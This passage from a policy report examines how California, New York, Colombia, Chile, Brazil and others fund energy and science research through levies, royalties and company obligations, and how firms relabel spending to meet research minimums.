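In 2020 the CPUC renewed EPIC through 2030 but questioned how well the utilities were running their part of it. In 2021 it let them continue on the condition that they explain their choice of projects better, consult outsiders and measure benefits. By 2025 its staff had found significant progress on nine of eleven criteria, and in February 2026 it approved the utilities' role for another five years.

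| Administrator | Annual budget | Project funding, 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Commission | 147.3 | 662.3 |
| PG&E | 18.4 | 83.0 |
| Southern California Edison | 15.1 | 68.1 |
| SDG&E | 3.2 | 14.6 |
| Total | 184.1 | 827.9 |

*$ million, before any adjustment for inflation.*

The project funding figure comes from SDG&E's *Joint IOU EPIC 5 Workshop* (2026) and equals 89.5% of the $925 million that customers will pay over the five years. The rest appears to be 10% for administration and 0.5% for the CPUC's oversight. In an earlier performance audit, Sjoberg Evashenk Consulting found that the administrators had generally followed the rules on collecting and spending the money, but warned that the Energy Commission might exceed its limit on administrative costs.

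These rules are a heavy burden for small programmes. SDG&E, which has one full-time employee for EPIC, told the CPUC that its participation might no longer serve the public interest if the utilities remained limited to demonstrations.

The CPUC's 2026 decision requires administrators to return interest to customers every year and to return any money they have neither spent nor committed by the end of each five-year cycle. Previously, they could carry unspent money into the next cycle. The new rule prevents a backlog like the one in Brazil, but it may encourage administrators to commit money hastily in the final year.

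All four administrators had to submit their plans by 26 August 2026. PG&E asks the CPUC to accept its plan in *Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company (U 39 E) for Approval* (2026). The request would raise PG&E's average price by 0.003 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.01%, according to *Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Rate Change Request* (2026). Customers already pay the charge, and these figures cover only the increase.

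### Two evaluations and the missing records

The consultancy Evergreen Economics has led two independent evaluations of EPIC. For the first, *Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) Evaluation* (2017), the team reviewed documents and project data, interviewed administrators, contractors and outsiders, and compared EPIC with other public research programmes. EPIC's budget for 2012–2017 was $874 million, but by the end of 2016 only 19 projects were complete, with 250 in progress, so the evaluators could judge procedures much better than results. They found that EPIC was on track and complied with its rules. But it had so many goals, with no order of priority, that they could not tell whether the administrators had chosen the best mix of projects. They recommended a single database covering all projects.

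The CPUC now has such a database, but the Energy Commission, which controlled four-fifths of the money, has mostly used its own. More than a decade into the program, it had still not given the CPUC the records needed to judge the results. This severely limited the second evaluation, Evergreen Economics' *Second Independent Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) Evaluation* (2025). The evaluators examined about 40 projects in detail, checked annual reports against the CPUC's database and interviewed staff. They found that the utilities' completed projects had taken 3.5 years on average, but they could not calculate a duration for the Energy Commission's projects because too many records were missing. They also could not assess EPIC's overall impact and had to rely on what the administrators told them.

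The administrators defended the programme. SDG&E said the evaluation raised no concerns about anyone's performance, and PG&E complained that the evaluators had not consulted it enough. A non-profit that runs start-up programmes for the Energy Commission said it had not known about the CPUC's database requirement. The CPUC ordered a more extensive evaluation for 2028, which may inform its decision on whether to continue EPIC after 2030.

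The Energy Commission measures success partly by private investment. Ng (2026), a manager at the agency, reported that the agency had invested $1.5 billion in 602 projects by the end of 2025, and that private investors had put in $19.8 billion after EPIC's support, a ratio of 13 to 1. This does not show that EPIC caused the investment, because an agency that picks promising companies will see many of them raise money, and some would have done so without a grant.

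Reported customer benefits are much smaller and cover few projects. Evergreen Economics noted that the agency's 2023 report listed $1.5 million in bill savings and 16,854 tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide from 18 projects, but gave no detailed method for either figure.

### New York's research authority

When the California Senate reviewed PIER in 2010, it asked the Energy Commission for records on moving the programme to an outside body, possibly one like the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA). NYSERDA is a public corporation that New York set up in 1975. Its original research budget comes from an assessment on gas and electricity companies, based on their sales in the state.

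New York's legislature sets the maximum total in its annual budget, and it allowed about $23 million a year in the early 2020s. The budget law has also limited each company's share to one cent per thousand cubic feet of gas and 0.010 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. An electricity company that sold 10 billion kilowatt-hours would owe at most:

10 billion × $0.0001 = $1 million

NYSERDA gets far more from a separate surcharge on customers' bills, which the state's Public Service Commission introduced in 1998 as New York opened its electricity market to competition. The surcharge began at about $78 million a year and had reached $175 million by 2006. It paid for research, energy efficiency and help for low-income households. In 2016 the commission created the Clean Energy Fund, which gave NYSERDA about $5.3 billion over ten years, mostly to get existing technology into use. Roughly $700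 million, or 13%, was for innovation and research. NYSERDA had begun as a research body, so research became a much smaller part of its work. But $70 million a year was about three times the old assessment, which suggests that the growth of deployment did not reduce research funding.

Both states award most of their research money through competitive calls. New York has one authority to run the calls and publish the results, whereas California has had four administrators. Evergreen Economics found in 2017 that having four administrators made it harder to share information than in programmes run by a single organisation. California has since made disclosure easier by no longer requiring a utility to secure intellectual property rights for the state if its project's results will be free for anyone to use.

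### Keeping the money out of the state budget

Both states have used energy funds for other purposes. California's legislature required PIER to transfer $10 million a year, about 13% of its electricity budget, to a fund for alternative fuels and vehicles. According to Jones, PIER's accounts also listed repayments from the state's general fund, which implies that the state had borrowed from PIER. New York's budget laws have used part of the research assessment for energy planning and the environment department's climate work. In 2009, to help close a budget gap, the state also took $90 million that NYSERDA had received from carbon permit auctions, though that money came from power generators rather than the research assessment.

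The two states later adopted similar protections. California's utilities hold the money for EPIC grants and transfer it to the Energy Commission only after a grant or contract has been approved. Under the Clean Energy Fund, New York's utilities kept customers' money until NYSERDA needed it for its programmes. Brazil's experience suggests that leaving the money with the companies makes it harder, but not impossible, for a government to take, since the government there eventually claimed some of the money companies held.

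## Mining and oil royalties reserved for science in Colombia and Chile

Colombia and Chile have funded research from what mining and oil companies pay the state, as Brazil did with CT-Petro. The companies do not have to do research themselves. Colombia's constitution has reserved a tenth of royalties for science since a 2011 reform. Chile introduced a mining tax in 2005 and promised to spend the money on innovation, but its constitution prevented Congress from writing that promise into the tax law.

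### Colombia's tenth

Before the 2011 reform, the departments (Colombia's provinces) and municipalities that produced oil and minerals received much of the royalty money directly. The Universidad Nacional de Colombia attributes the reform to official reports of mismanagement and well-known corruption cases in those places. Congreso de Colombia's *Acto Legislativo 05 de 2011* (2011) spread the money more widely, assigning 10% of royalties to a new science fund, 10% to local pensions and up to 30% to a savings fund.

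The reform divided the science money among the departments instead of giving it to Colciencias, the national research agency. Diego Otero Prada, a former deputy mining minister, warned in July 2011 that governors and mayors would control the money and research would become fragmented and subject to political patronage. Jaime Restrepo Cuartas, who ran Colciencias from 2010 to 2012, later said that the fund was mainly for regional development and should not count as a contribution to the national science system.

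A project had to pass through four stages:

1. Anyone could draft a proposal, but only a governor could submit it.
2. Colciencias assembled a panel of experts to assess it.
3. A joint board, known as the OCAD, decided whether to fund it. The board included three ministries, the national planning department, Colciencias, six governors and six universities.
4. After approval, the governor's office usually ran the project and spent the money.

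The universities had a vote in the third stage, but their vote couldn't help a proposal that no governor had submitted. The Universidad Nacional de Colombia bulletin *Regalías para fortalecer ciencia, tecnología e innovación como motor de desarrollo regional* (2017) concluded that Colombia in practice had 33 science funds instead of one.

### Money left idle

By 2015 the board had approved 271 projects worth about 2.2 trillion pesos, according to the comptroller, Colombia's public auditor. Governors' offices ran 201 of them, worth close to 1.8 trillion. Universities, Colciencias and other bodies ran the remaining 70, with 22% of the money.

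Another 1.5 trillion pesos, roughly US$500 million at 2017 exchange rates, had piled up between 2012 and 2015. If the two sums cover everything the fund received, about 40% of its money had no project:

1.5 ÷ (2.2 + 1.5) ≈ 0.41

Some departments had spent nothing. Colciencias's deputy director said the royalty system had enough money to carry out all the projects. Yet Colciencias received 11,000 proposals between 2012 and 2016, and only 256 reached the fund, according to the Universidad Nacional de Colombia. Many of the proposals may have been weak. The fund must also have considered projects outside those 256, because it had already approved 271 by 2015.

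Approved projects did not always start promptly either. Using the planning department's data, the comptroller found that the share of projects that had not begun ranged from 3% to 45% across ten departments.

Juan Carulla, a professor of animal science, described delays in an 11-billion-peso project to improve milk production on 400 farms, which the government of Cundinamarca, the department around Bogotá, requested in 2013. Work began two years after Carulla submitted the proposal because the institutions had to settle contracts and ownership, and the money then arrived late. The project involved more than 50 specialists, and a supervisor who could not be expert in all their fields checked the budget in great detail. Managers of another farm project, the first that the fund approved, trained 672 people in administration to handle the paperwork for royalty-funded projects.

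### Projects that auditors questioned

In November 2019 the board approved a project to help small businesses in the department of Atlántico innovate in farming and food production. Sur's *Ni las regalías para la ciencia se salvan de la corrupción*, an article on a Colombian opinion site, reports that the comptroller later found more than 15.3 billion pesos had been diverted. Most of the money went to businesses with no connection to farming, including clinics, opticians and advertising agencies. An audit finding does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

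Auditors could not account for more than 69 billion pesos in scholarship projects in Chocó and Magdalena, according to Contraloría General de la República's *Más de $69.000 millones sin soporte* (2026). They found no proof of study, lists of recipients, records of payments or progress reports, although scholarships should be relatively easy to verify because universities can confirm who enrolled. The departments could not show that students had completed their degrees, though some may well have.

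Other projects reached the people they were meant for. The farm project that trained the administrators cost 50.5 billion pesos, covered 22 crops and livestock products, and involved more than 2,900 people, including farmers, teachers and students. Its director said dairy farmers in the town of Guatavita had increased milk production by managing their pastures better. Rincón Martínez, who examined projects from 2012 to 2016 in two departments affected by the armed conflict, concluded that the fund had succeeded in redistributing royalties, which was one of the reform's aims but is different from producing good research.

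### Open calls since 2017

In 2017 Congress amended the constitution so that the fund would choose projects through open, competitive calls. The Universidad Nacional expected the institutions proposing projects to run them as well, which would end the governors' control over both stages. Britain's energy regulator had also moved to competitions for large projects, but the bidders there were network companies that already had the staff to run them.

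A further constitutional reform in 2019 kept the science share at 10% of royalties and reserved at least two of those ten percentage points for work related to the environment and sustainable development. Law 2056 of 2020 set out the details, and the old fund became an "allocation" for science. Each department kept the cash it had not committed or spent, according to OCAD de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación's *Acuerdo No. 15 del 23 de febrero de 2022* (2022). The board was still electing a president and deciding on projects in April 2025, according to OCAD de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación's *Acuerdo No. 55 del 24/04/2025* (2025).

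The changes do not seem to have sped up spending much. In 2020 the board approved 55 projects to strengthen regional laboratories during the pandemic. That November, the Contraloría General de la República warned in *Contraloría General detecta 99 alertas en proyectos contratados con recursos de regalías* (2020) that science projects worth 321 billion pesos would come too late for the worst phase of the pandemic. By 5 August 2022, five weeks after the health emergency had ended, only 14 of the 55 projects were complete and one had not spent anything, according to the Procuraduría General de la Nación (2022), which investigates misconduct by public officials. The laboratories may still be useful after the emergency.

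The same body has since warned of significant delays in approving and carrying out science projects, with 6.9 trillion pesos available for 2025–2026. Sur's *Regalías billonarias para la ciencia, la tecnología y la innovación* attributes the accumulation of funds to rigid legal rules. The 6.9 trillion is not directly comparable with the 1.5 trillion from the early years, because prices have risen and the newer figure is the total available for two years, not just unspent money from earlier years. Still, a decade after the first complaints, the main problem was again that money was arriving faster than the system could use it.

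Open calls can improve the choice of projects, but they also require someone to write the terms, wait for bids, have experts assess them and handle appeals before any work starts. If the departments' main weakness was a shortage of people who could prepare and manage research projects, fairer selection would not fix that.

### Chile's tax and the promise attached to it

Chile's large private mines expanded rapidly in the 1990s, but most paid no income tax that decade. In 2002 Exxon agreed to sell one of them, Disputada de Las Condes, for about US$1.3 billion. Disputada had paid no income tax in 24 years of operation because it carried forward losses. The sale caused public anger, and the government began to seek a special charge on mining.

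In July 2004, President Ricardo Lagos sent Chile's Congress a bill, *Establece regalía minera ad-valorem y crea Fondo de Innovación para la Competitividad* (Presidencia de la República, 2004), that combined a 3% royalty on metal sales, after certain costs, with a fund for science and innovation. Lagos argued that the state owned the minerals but received nothing for them, and that because they would one day run out, the country should use the money to build something that could replace them. He noted that Chile spent 0.6% of its national income on research, compared with an average of 2.8% in innovative countries.

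The bill required at least 80% of the fund's money to benefit identifiable regions, especially mining regions, and all of it to go through a competition. But the bill gave the fund no share of the royalty, only whatever the annual budget provided plus any donations.

The reason was the constitution, which requires taxes to go into the general treasury and generally prohibits tying them to a particular use. A government could say that a mining tax was for science, and Congress could vote for it on that understanding, but the tax law could not guarantee that the money would be spent on science.

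The royalty failed to win the majority it needed. In January 2005 the government returned with a tax on mining companies' operating income, which Congress passed within months as Ministerio de Hacienda's *Establece un impuesto específico a la actividad minera* (2005). Large existing mines paid 4%. From 2018 most large mines paid between 5% and 14%, depending on their profit margin. The state copper commission works through an example in Cochilco's *Balance sobre el Impuesto Específico a la Actividad Minera* (2022). A company with sales of 110 and costs of 50 has an operating income of 60, and at that margin the rate is 7.4%. The tax counts as one of the company's own costs, so the company pays slightly less than 7.4% of 60:

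0.074 ÷ 1.074 × 60 ≈ 4.13

That tax equals 3.8% of sales. If the copper price falls, both the taxable income and the tax rate fall, so the tax drops much faster than revenue. Between 2018 and 2021, annual receipts varied from US$250 million to US$629 million. A research budget tied to this tax would have been even less stable than the obligations in Brazil's oil contracts, which is one reason to set research funding through the budget instead.

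Senators debated a separate bill for the innovation fund in late 2005. The Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional's record of the debate, *Creación de Fondo de Innovación para la Competitividad*, shows how loose the arrangement was. The government had already set up an advisory council by decree to recommend how to spend the first money. Its chairman, Senator Edgardo Boeninger, told colleagues the council would say nothing about the fund "because it does not exist". Senator José Antonio Viera-Gallo objected that the president could accept, reject or ignore the council's advice. Ricardo Núñez, who wanted a desert research institute in the mining north, said he would vote against the bill because it mixed the mining money with the rest of the state's science spending.

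### What the innovation fund received

The fund started in 2006 through the annual budget. A second fund followed in 2010, when Chile raised the mining tax to help pay for rebuilding after an earthquake. The second fund pays for public works by regional and local governments, not research. Cochilco compared the money assigned to the two funds with the tax that private mines declared:

| 2013–2019 | US$ million | Share of tax declared |
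|---|---|---|
| Mining tax declared | 2,076 | 100% |
| Assigned to the two funds | 2,342 | 113% |
| Of which directly to regions | 890 | 43% |
| Of which to mining regions | 490 | 24% |

*Regional amounts calculated from Cochilco's percentages.*

On these figures, the government more than kept its promise overall. About a fifth of the money belonged to the public works fund, so the innovation fund alone received roughly nine-tenths of the tax. However, the choice of period makes the government's record look better, because most large mines paid only 4% from 2013 to 2017.

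It is much less certain whether the money added to existing research spending. The innovation fund paid for programmes run by CORFO, the state development agency, and CONICYT, the research council, both of which were funding research long before the tax. If the finance ministry gave either agency 10 billion pesos through the fund and cut its ordinary budget by the same amount, researchers would gain nothing even though the fund would look larger. In 2005 Viera-Gallo put state spending on science at US$138 million a year and the expected mining money at more than US$150 million, so spending should have more than doubled if all the mining money was additional.

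Senator Augusto Parra had told the Senate that the fund would help Chile raise national research spending to at least 1% of national income, but spending did not come close to that level. The World Bank puts it at 0.4% in 2023, lower than the 0.6% that Lagos cited in 2004, though differences in measurement may explain the apparent fall.

The mining regions also received less than some senators had expected. Senator Jaime Orpis understood that 60% of the fund would stay there, but only 21% of the combined money went directly to those regions. Some of the national programmes' spending may also have reached the mining regions, which received almost five times as much regional money per person as other regions.

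### How Chile's regions spent their share

From 2008, about a quarter of the innovation fund went to regional governments. Their budget was 31.7 billion pesos in 2011 and 56.5 billion in 2020. *Programa Provisión Fondo de Innovación para la Competitividad (FIC Regional)* (Reyes, Calderón and Maza, 2011) was the first evaluation. *Programa Fondo de Innovación para la Competitividad Regional (FIC-R)* (Ropert, Cea and colleagues, 2020) was the second and covered 1,209 projects between 2016 and 2019.

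Regional governments spent 97% of their available budget, a much higher share than Colombia's departments had spent. Each region had only two to seven people on the programme, usually with other duties as well. In the nine regions that supplied figures, each person handled 28 projects on average. The first payment came four to eight months after a region began drafting the terms of a call.

This may be partly because regions could avoid competition. They awarded 45% of new projects directly, although Lagos had originally planned to make every project compete. They also relied on a few experienced recipients, with CORFO and the University of Chile accounting for more than half of the spending by public bodies. The evaluators thought this concentration might reflect growing expertise, but warned that it also gave the recipients power they could use for their own benefit.

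Although the spending rate was high, 30% of the 535 projects the evaluators checked fell outside their region's priority industries. In the Santiago region the figure was 62%. Officials monitored paperwork and spending but not technical results, and no region kept records of who had benefited. The projects the evaluators could list accounted for 139 billion pesos, only 61% of the total budget for those years. Incomplete records probably explain some of that gap, since the evaluators complained of missing information throughout.

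Only three regions had evaluated their own programmes. In Tarapacá, in the far north, 61.5% of the people interviewed said they had become more competitive since their project. This is modest evidence of success, because the evaluation did not compare them with similar businesses that had received no support.

### The 2023 royalty

In 2023 Chile replaced its mining tax with a royalty that took effect in January 2024. Large copper producers now pay 1% of their copper sales plus a charge on operating profit. Under the law, regions and municipalities are also to receive about US$450 million a year through three funds.

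One of these, the Regional Fund for Productivity and Development, replaced the regional innovation fund. It can pay for scientific and technological research, business support and broader regional development, with no guaranteed minimum for research. Regions therefore have more money than before and more freedom to spend it on purposes other than research. According to Consejo CTCI's *Sistematización y Caracterización de Estrategias Regionales* (2025), a 2018 law also requires each region to have a science committee, led by its elected governor, to advise on a regional strategy.

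The original innovation fund is still a budget heading. *Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos Año 2026*, the finance ministry's budget bill from DIPRES, lists it under the economy ministry with the label "entrepreneurship".

### Whether the legal guarantee mattered

There is better evidence that Colombia secured money it couldn't spend than that Chile, which could spend the money, never secured it. For at least seven years, Chile's budgets gave the two funds more than the amount of mining tax declared. But the government did not keep the link to new research and to the mining regions. Since 2020 it has also spread the national part of the innovation fund across several budget headings, which makes the promise much harder to check.

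Colombia's guarantee let departments carry unspent science money forward, whereas Brazil's science fund lost what it did not spend each year. The constitution protected Colombia's money from annual budget cuts, but Congress could amend the constitution, and it easily found the votes once a large sum had sat unused for years. The 2017 amendment also moved part of the fund's idle balances to transport projects needed for the peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas.

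A shortage of staff also doesn't fully explain the difference in spending. Chile's regional teams were small too, but they could pay established institutions directly, while a Colombian project needed a governor's backing, a national board's approval and then, in most cases, the governor's office to run it. Direct payment helped Chile spend the money but reduced competition for it. Colombia has since chosen more competition, and in 2026 it still has trillions of pesos to allocate.

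## How companies relabel required research or steer it to themselves

Companies that spend the money themselves, as they do in Brazil and Newfoundland, can meet a research requirement without doing more research. Some already do enough to comply, and others can relabel ordinary costs as research or count projects they would have paid for anyway. Public officials can also steer the money to themselves when they control it. In Colombia, governors' offices ran most of the projects that governors had put forward.

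### The arithmetic of a minimum

If a law requires companies to spend 1% of revenue on research, a company with revenue of R$1 billion must spend R$10 million. A company of that size that already spends R$30 million can comply by listing a third of its existing research on a form. One that spends only R$2 million must report another R$8 million. It can pay for new research, or it can move R$8 million of maintenance costs into its research account, which costs it nothing extra because it had to do the maintenance anyway.

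If each company reports exactly the minimum, the regulator records R$20 million whatever the second company does:

| What the second company does | Reported by both | New research |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for R$8 million of new research | 20 | 8 |
| Pays for R$3 million and renames R$5 million | 20 | 3 |
| Renames R$8 million | 20 | 0 |

*R$ million a year.*

Even when both companies report honestly, only 40% of the recorded total is new. The total can also hide a decline at the first company. If its managers come to see 1% as the normal level and cut research from R$30 million to R$20 million, both companies still comply.

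Total reported spending is therefore only an upper limit on what a rule has added. Brazil's electricity companies reported spending R$5.25 billion on their own projects between 2011 and 2019, and the law could have added any amount up to that total. A narrower range would require estimating what the companies would have spent without the law. The TCU audit could not provide that estimate because its scope excluded the companies' internal research programmes. If a company had moved a project from its internal programme to the required one, the auditors would have seen it only in the required programme.

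Where customers pay for required research through their tariffs, the first company even gains from the rule, because it can move R$10 million of existing projects into the required programme and charge customers for work its shareholders used to fund.

### Renaming ordinary work

The clearest example of relabelling in energy comes from Brazil's early efficiency programmes, in which utilities counted measures against electricity theft and improvements to their own buildings as efficiency work. Evidence that companies relabel other work as research is thinner. In 2006, ANP examined 202 projects that oil companies proposed under the research clause and found 18 of them, about one in eleven, ineligible, as Turchi, De Negri and De Negri report in *Impactos Tecnológicos das Parcerias da PETROBRAS com Universidades, Centros de Pesquisa* (2013). However, a company can propose ineligible work in good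 faith.

The usual standard for deciding what counts as research is the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, which requires an activity to meet all five of its criteria. For a business, "novel" means that the findings are new to the company and not already in use in its industry, so a utility that copies a neighbour's method is not doing research. "Uncertain" covers the cost and time needed as well as the result. "Systematic" means that someone planned the work, budgeted for it and kept records. The results can stay secret if the company records them in a form other researchers could use.

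These criteria easily separate a laboratory experiment from a routine repair. Much of what an energy company does lies in between, and the manual often divides a single activity in two:

| Activity | Research | Not research |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Building and testing it to improve the design | Making more copies after it has passed its tests |
| Pilot plant | Running it to gather data on a new process | Running it as a normal production unit |
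| Fault repair | Further research that a fault shows to be necessary | Finding the fault and making minor changes |
| Data collection | Gathering data as an integral part of a research project | Keeping routine records |
| Software | Creating better algorithms with new techniques | Building business software with known methods |

The same engineers, equipment and invoices can be classified as research or routine work. An accountant can confirm that a company paid an engineer for 200 hours, but not whether anyone in the industry already knew the answer to the problem she was working on. The OECD says that finding the point where development becomes routine takes "engineering judgement". It wrote its manual for statistical surveys, in which a company has little to gain by stretching its answers, whereas under a spending requirement every borderline decision has financial consequences.

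Research spending is especially hard to judge in large projects. When a company builds the first power station of a new type, under the manual only the extra cost of the experimental design counts as research. If the station costs R$500 million and a conventional one would have cost R$440 million, the company can count R$60 million. But the conventional station is never built, so its cost has to be estimated, usually by the company itself. A company that lowers this estimate raises the research spending it can claim by the same amount.

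The best check is a technical review before the work starts, by someone who knows the industry's existing methods. Newfoundland's regulator offers companies a decision at that stage. Regulators can also compare research spending with related budgets. If reported research rises by R$8 million and maintenance spending falls by the same amount, while crews do as much maintenance as before, the company has probably relabelled maintenance as research.

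### Relabelling at a tax threshold in China

The best measurement of relabelling uses this second kind of check, but it concerns a tax incentive outside energy. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied China's InnoCom programme, which lowers the income tax rate to 15% for companies that obtain high-tech status. The standard rate has been 25% since 2008. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research, which since 2008 has been 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones.

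A large company can get the full tax cut if it reports spending 3% of its revenue on research, but it gets nothing at 2.9%. Companies that set their research budgets only to suit their business would have no reason to cluster just above 3%. Tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year show a great deal of this clustering, which economists call bunching. Each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which had low tax rates before 2008, began to bunch at 3% only after the government abolished those rates. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the bunching.

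The economists fitted a smooth curve to data from companies too far from the threshold to respond to it, and used it to estimate how many companies would have reported each level of research without the tax cut. Comparing this estimate with the actual distribution, they found that in 2011 the programme raised reported research by about 25% among large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

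They then looked for the source of the increase. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with items such as office equipment, business travel and administrators' salaries. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped abruptly. For large companies the drop equalled 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of their 3% threshold. Companies far from the thresholds showed no such pattern.

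Companies that seek the tax cut differ from those that do not, so the drop alone does not give the relabelled share. Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company decides whether to seek the tax cut and, if so, how much real research to do and how much to relabel. They adjusted it until 30,000 simulated companies behaved like the large companies in the tax data. In the model, companies relabelled an average of 24.2% of reported research, with a share of 4.3% at the tenth percentile and 42.3% at the ninetieth. At the average rate, a large company with sales of 1 billion yuan that reported the minimum of 30 million would have relabelled about 7.3 million.

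The programme still produced real research. After using their model to remove relabelled spending, the economists found that research spending at the median participating company rose by 16.4%. Part of the drop in other expenses may also have been genuine, if companies cut administration to pay for research or began to count research they had previously missed. When the economists treated a quarter of the drop as genuine, their other main estimates barely changed.

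The 24% figure cannot be applied directly to energy companies. InnoCom is voluntary, and between half and two-thirds of the large companies that could have responded did not take part. The participants that found it hardest to expand their research relabelled the most. A compulsory rule would bring in companies with even fewer research opportunities, which could make relabelling worse. On the other hand, energy obligations are usually 1% of revenue or less, and a company that narrowly misses its minimum does not lose a large tax cut.

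The Chinese companies also relabelled despite a special audit of every applicant. Checks still mattered, because in the model relabelling became much more costly as the amount grew. The model also suggested that a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than a tax credit for everyone, since inspectors can concentrate on fewer companies. ANEEL, by contrast, had a small staff and thousands of projects.

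### Replacing voluntary projects

A company can also take research it had already planned and count it towards the requirement. Checking projects against the Frascati definition cannot reveal this, because the work really is research.

The best evidence is Mobil's estimate that its ordinary research spending at Newfoundland's Terra Nova field would have exceeded its obligation. Mobil was seeking compensation for extra spending, so it had reason to understate its ordinary spending. But the estimate covers only one field and four years. Petrobras, which had a large research centre before Brazil's oil clause existed, could likewise have counted research it would have done anyway toward its obligation.

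A regulator could count only spending above a baseline, such as a company's average over the previous three years, to keep companies from meeting the obligation with research they already do. But this would demand the most from companies that had done the most research, and a company that expected the rule could cut its budget beforehand to lower its baseline. It is simpler to reserve part of the money for outside institutions or a common fund. A company may already have supported outside research, but it would find it harder to count its own laboratory's ordinary budget toward this requirement.

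### Affiliates, industry bodies and buildings

When a company hires its own affiliate to do required research, the money stays within the corporate group, and the group can profit by inflating the price. Brazil's closest example is the research centre CEPEL, because some companies can use required research money to pay their existing contributions to it. In 2017 the TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, issued several orders to CEPEL and the power company Eletrobras after auditing how they used research funds. These facts are good evidence that companies could use required money to replace an existing commitment, but they do not establish that CEPEL overcharged anyone.

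Regulators can require companies to disclose ownership ties and compare an affiliate's price with outside bids. A limit on in-house spending is cruder but takes fewer staff to enforce. Brazil's older oil contracts capped such spending at half of the obligation.

Companies can also pool their money in an industry body that they control. Brazil's electricity companies can do something similar by giving their share to a recognised research institution. Pooling lets all the companies that pay for a discovery use it, but the largest contributors may choose the subjects or use the body for technical services they would otherwise have to buy. The evidence for this in the energy cases is weak, since the TCU's complaint about CEPEL concerned unchecked payments, not the contributors' influence over its research. Independent board members, open calls for proposals and published results would make such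 influence easier to detect.

Overheads and buildings can use up research money even when it goes to a university. In August 2006, ANP issued its first authorisations under its 2005 rules, for 36 laboratory projects. Research coordinators told Turchi and colleagues that work with Petrobras had created 165 laboratories and refurbished or expanded another 268. They said the laboratories had helped them take on further projects, so these figures are evidence of investment rather than padding. To find padding, a regulator would have to compare construction prices with those of similar buildings and check who is using the equipment some years later. A fixed limit on overheads, like California's, also helps.

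### Projects that help only the company

The evidence of self-dealing is strongest for the choice of projects. *Enquadramento analítico para uma avaliação do Programa de P&D da ANEEL* (2022) points out that Brazil's electricity companies have wide freedom to choose their research subjects. Spending in the programme's first round and interviews two decades later both showed that the companies preferred short-term work that helped them. The TCU's list of apparently irrelevant project titles adds little to this evidence. British network companies also favoured projects close to their own business, even though they had to compete for the money.

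A company that spends the money this way may break no rules, and its projects may pass every part of the Frascati test. The reviewer therefore has to ask who else could use the result and whether they will be able to obtain it. Publication makes the result easier to obtain. Calls for proposals can make it more useful to others if the regulator, rather than the companies, chooses the subjects.

University researchers can find it hard to resist a company's influence. In the groups that Turchi and colleagues surveyed, 8,212 of 16,636 members were working on Petrobras projects in 2008–2009. Coordinators complained that the company did not tell them what became of their results. A customer that supports about half of a research community can shape its agenda without misusing any money.

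### Estimates of additionality in Brazil

Lopes, Silva Neto and Costa note that systematic studies of the effects of Brazil's oil clause are still scarce. Econometric studies have mostly measured what researchers produced rather than how much research the rule added.

The most informative comparison, a chapter by Sérgio Kannebley and Murilo Carolo in Turchi and colleagues' book, examines the publications of 784 Brazilian researchers, only some of whom had received oil research money. Funding from CT-Petro, the public fund, led researchers to publish more articles in indexed journals, while direct contracts with Petrobras had no effect on the number of articles. The benefit appeared in engineering, where Petrobras has the most influence, but not in more established fields that depend less on the company.

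The result is consistent with the worry that company-directed research serves the company, but there are other explanations. A contract may forbid publication, or may be meant to produce a working valve rather than an article. Public funders may also choose researchers who were already about to become more productive, which a statistical comparison can only partly correct. The estimate also does not isolate the effect of the clause, because CT-Petro's money came from royalties and Petrobras had contracts with universities before the clause took full effect.

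Another chapter, by Dea Fioravante and Leonardo Aguirre, found that Petrobras's suppliers were more likely than other companies to cooperate with research institutions. Petrobras may have encouraged this, or it may have bought from companies that were already capable of research. The book resulted from an agreement between Petrobras and Ipea, a federal economic research institute, and Petrobras supported its publication.

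For electricity, Ipea's *Inovação tecnológica no setor elétrico brasileiro*, produced in partnership with ANEEL, assessed the programme's economic and technological impacts. A thesis by Lacerda (2007) used the companies' patent filings to examine whether their projects met the sector's technical needs or only responded to regulatory risk. Patents are weak evidence for this, because a company may patent something it would have invented without the law.

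Brazil's rules also make a study like the Chinese one difficult. Companies of the same type owe the same percentage, so there is no natural comparison group. Wind and solar generators were exempt, but their equipment and technical problems differ from those of a large hydroelectric company. A convincing estimate would need each company's voluntary research spending before and after its obligation began, and the regulators have not systematically collected those figures.

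### When self-interest is useful

Oil companies defend their freedom to choose which research they fund. Souza (2019), in a presentation at an industry forum on equipment inspection, argued that this freedom helps identify critical and strategic needs directly. A company also has a reason to use a result that solves its own problem, whereas a university may produce a good prototype that nobody wants. These are serious arguments, because regulators rarely know which equipment keeps failing.

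How far they go depends on how the benefits divide. Take three projects that each cost R$10 million:

| Project | Benefit to the company | Benefit to others | Without a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | The company pays for it |
| B | 6 | 9 | Nobody pays for it |
| C | 1 | 20 | Nobody pays for it |

*R$ million.*

Self-interest is most useful in project B, because the company would not pay for the project voluntarily but gains enough from the result to use it. The company has little reason to use the result of project C, so a public fund would have to find someone else who will. But a company with R$10 million to spend and a free choice will pick project A, which it would have paid for anyway, so the requirement will not add any research.

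The companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them propose projects, but a weaker reason to let them make the final choice. Letting them choose also does not guarantee that they will use the results. British network companies were slow to use results even from trials they had selected themselves. Ofgem's competitions and ANEEL's strategic calls let assessors compare proposed projects before the company spends anything. A reviewer who sees a project two years after it ends can confirm that it was research, but can no longer choose a different one.

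## Why regulated monopolies and concession holders could carry the obligation

Research obligations have lasted in energy partly because companies can often pass the cost on to others. An electricity network operator can charge its customers more, and an oil company can offer the state less for a field.

### How a distributor passes the cost on

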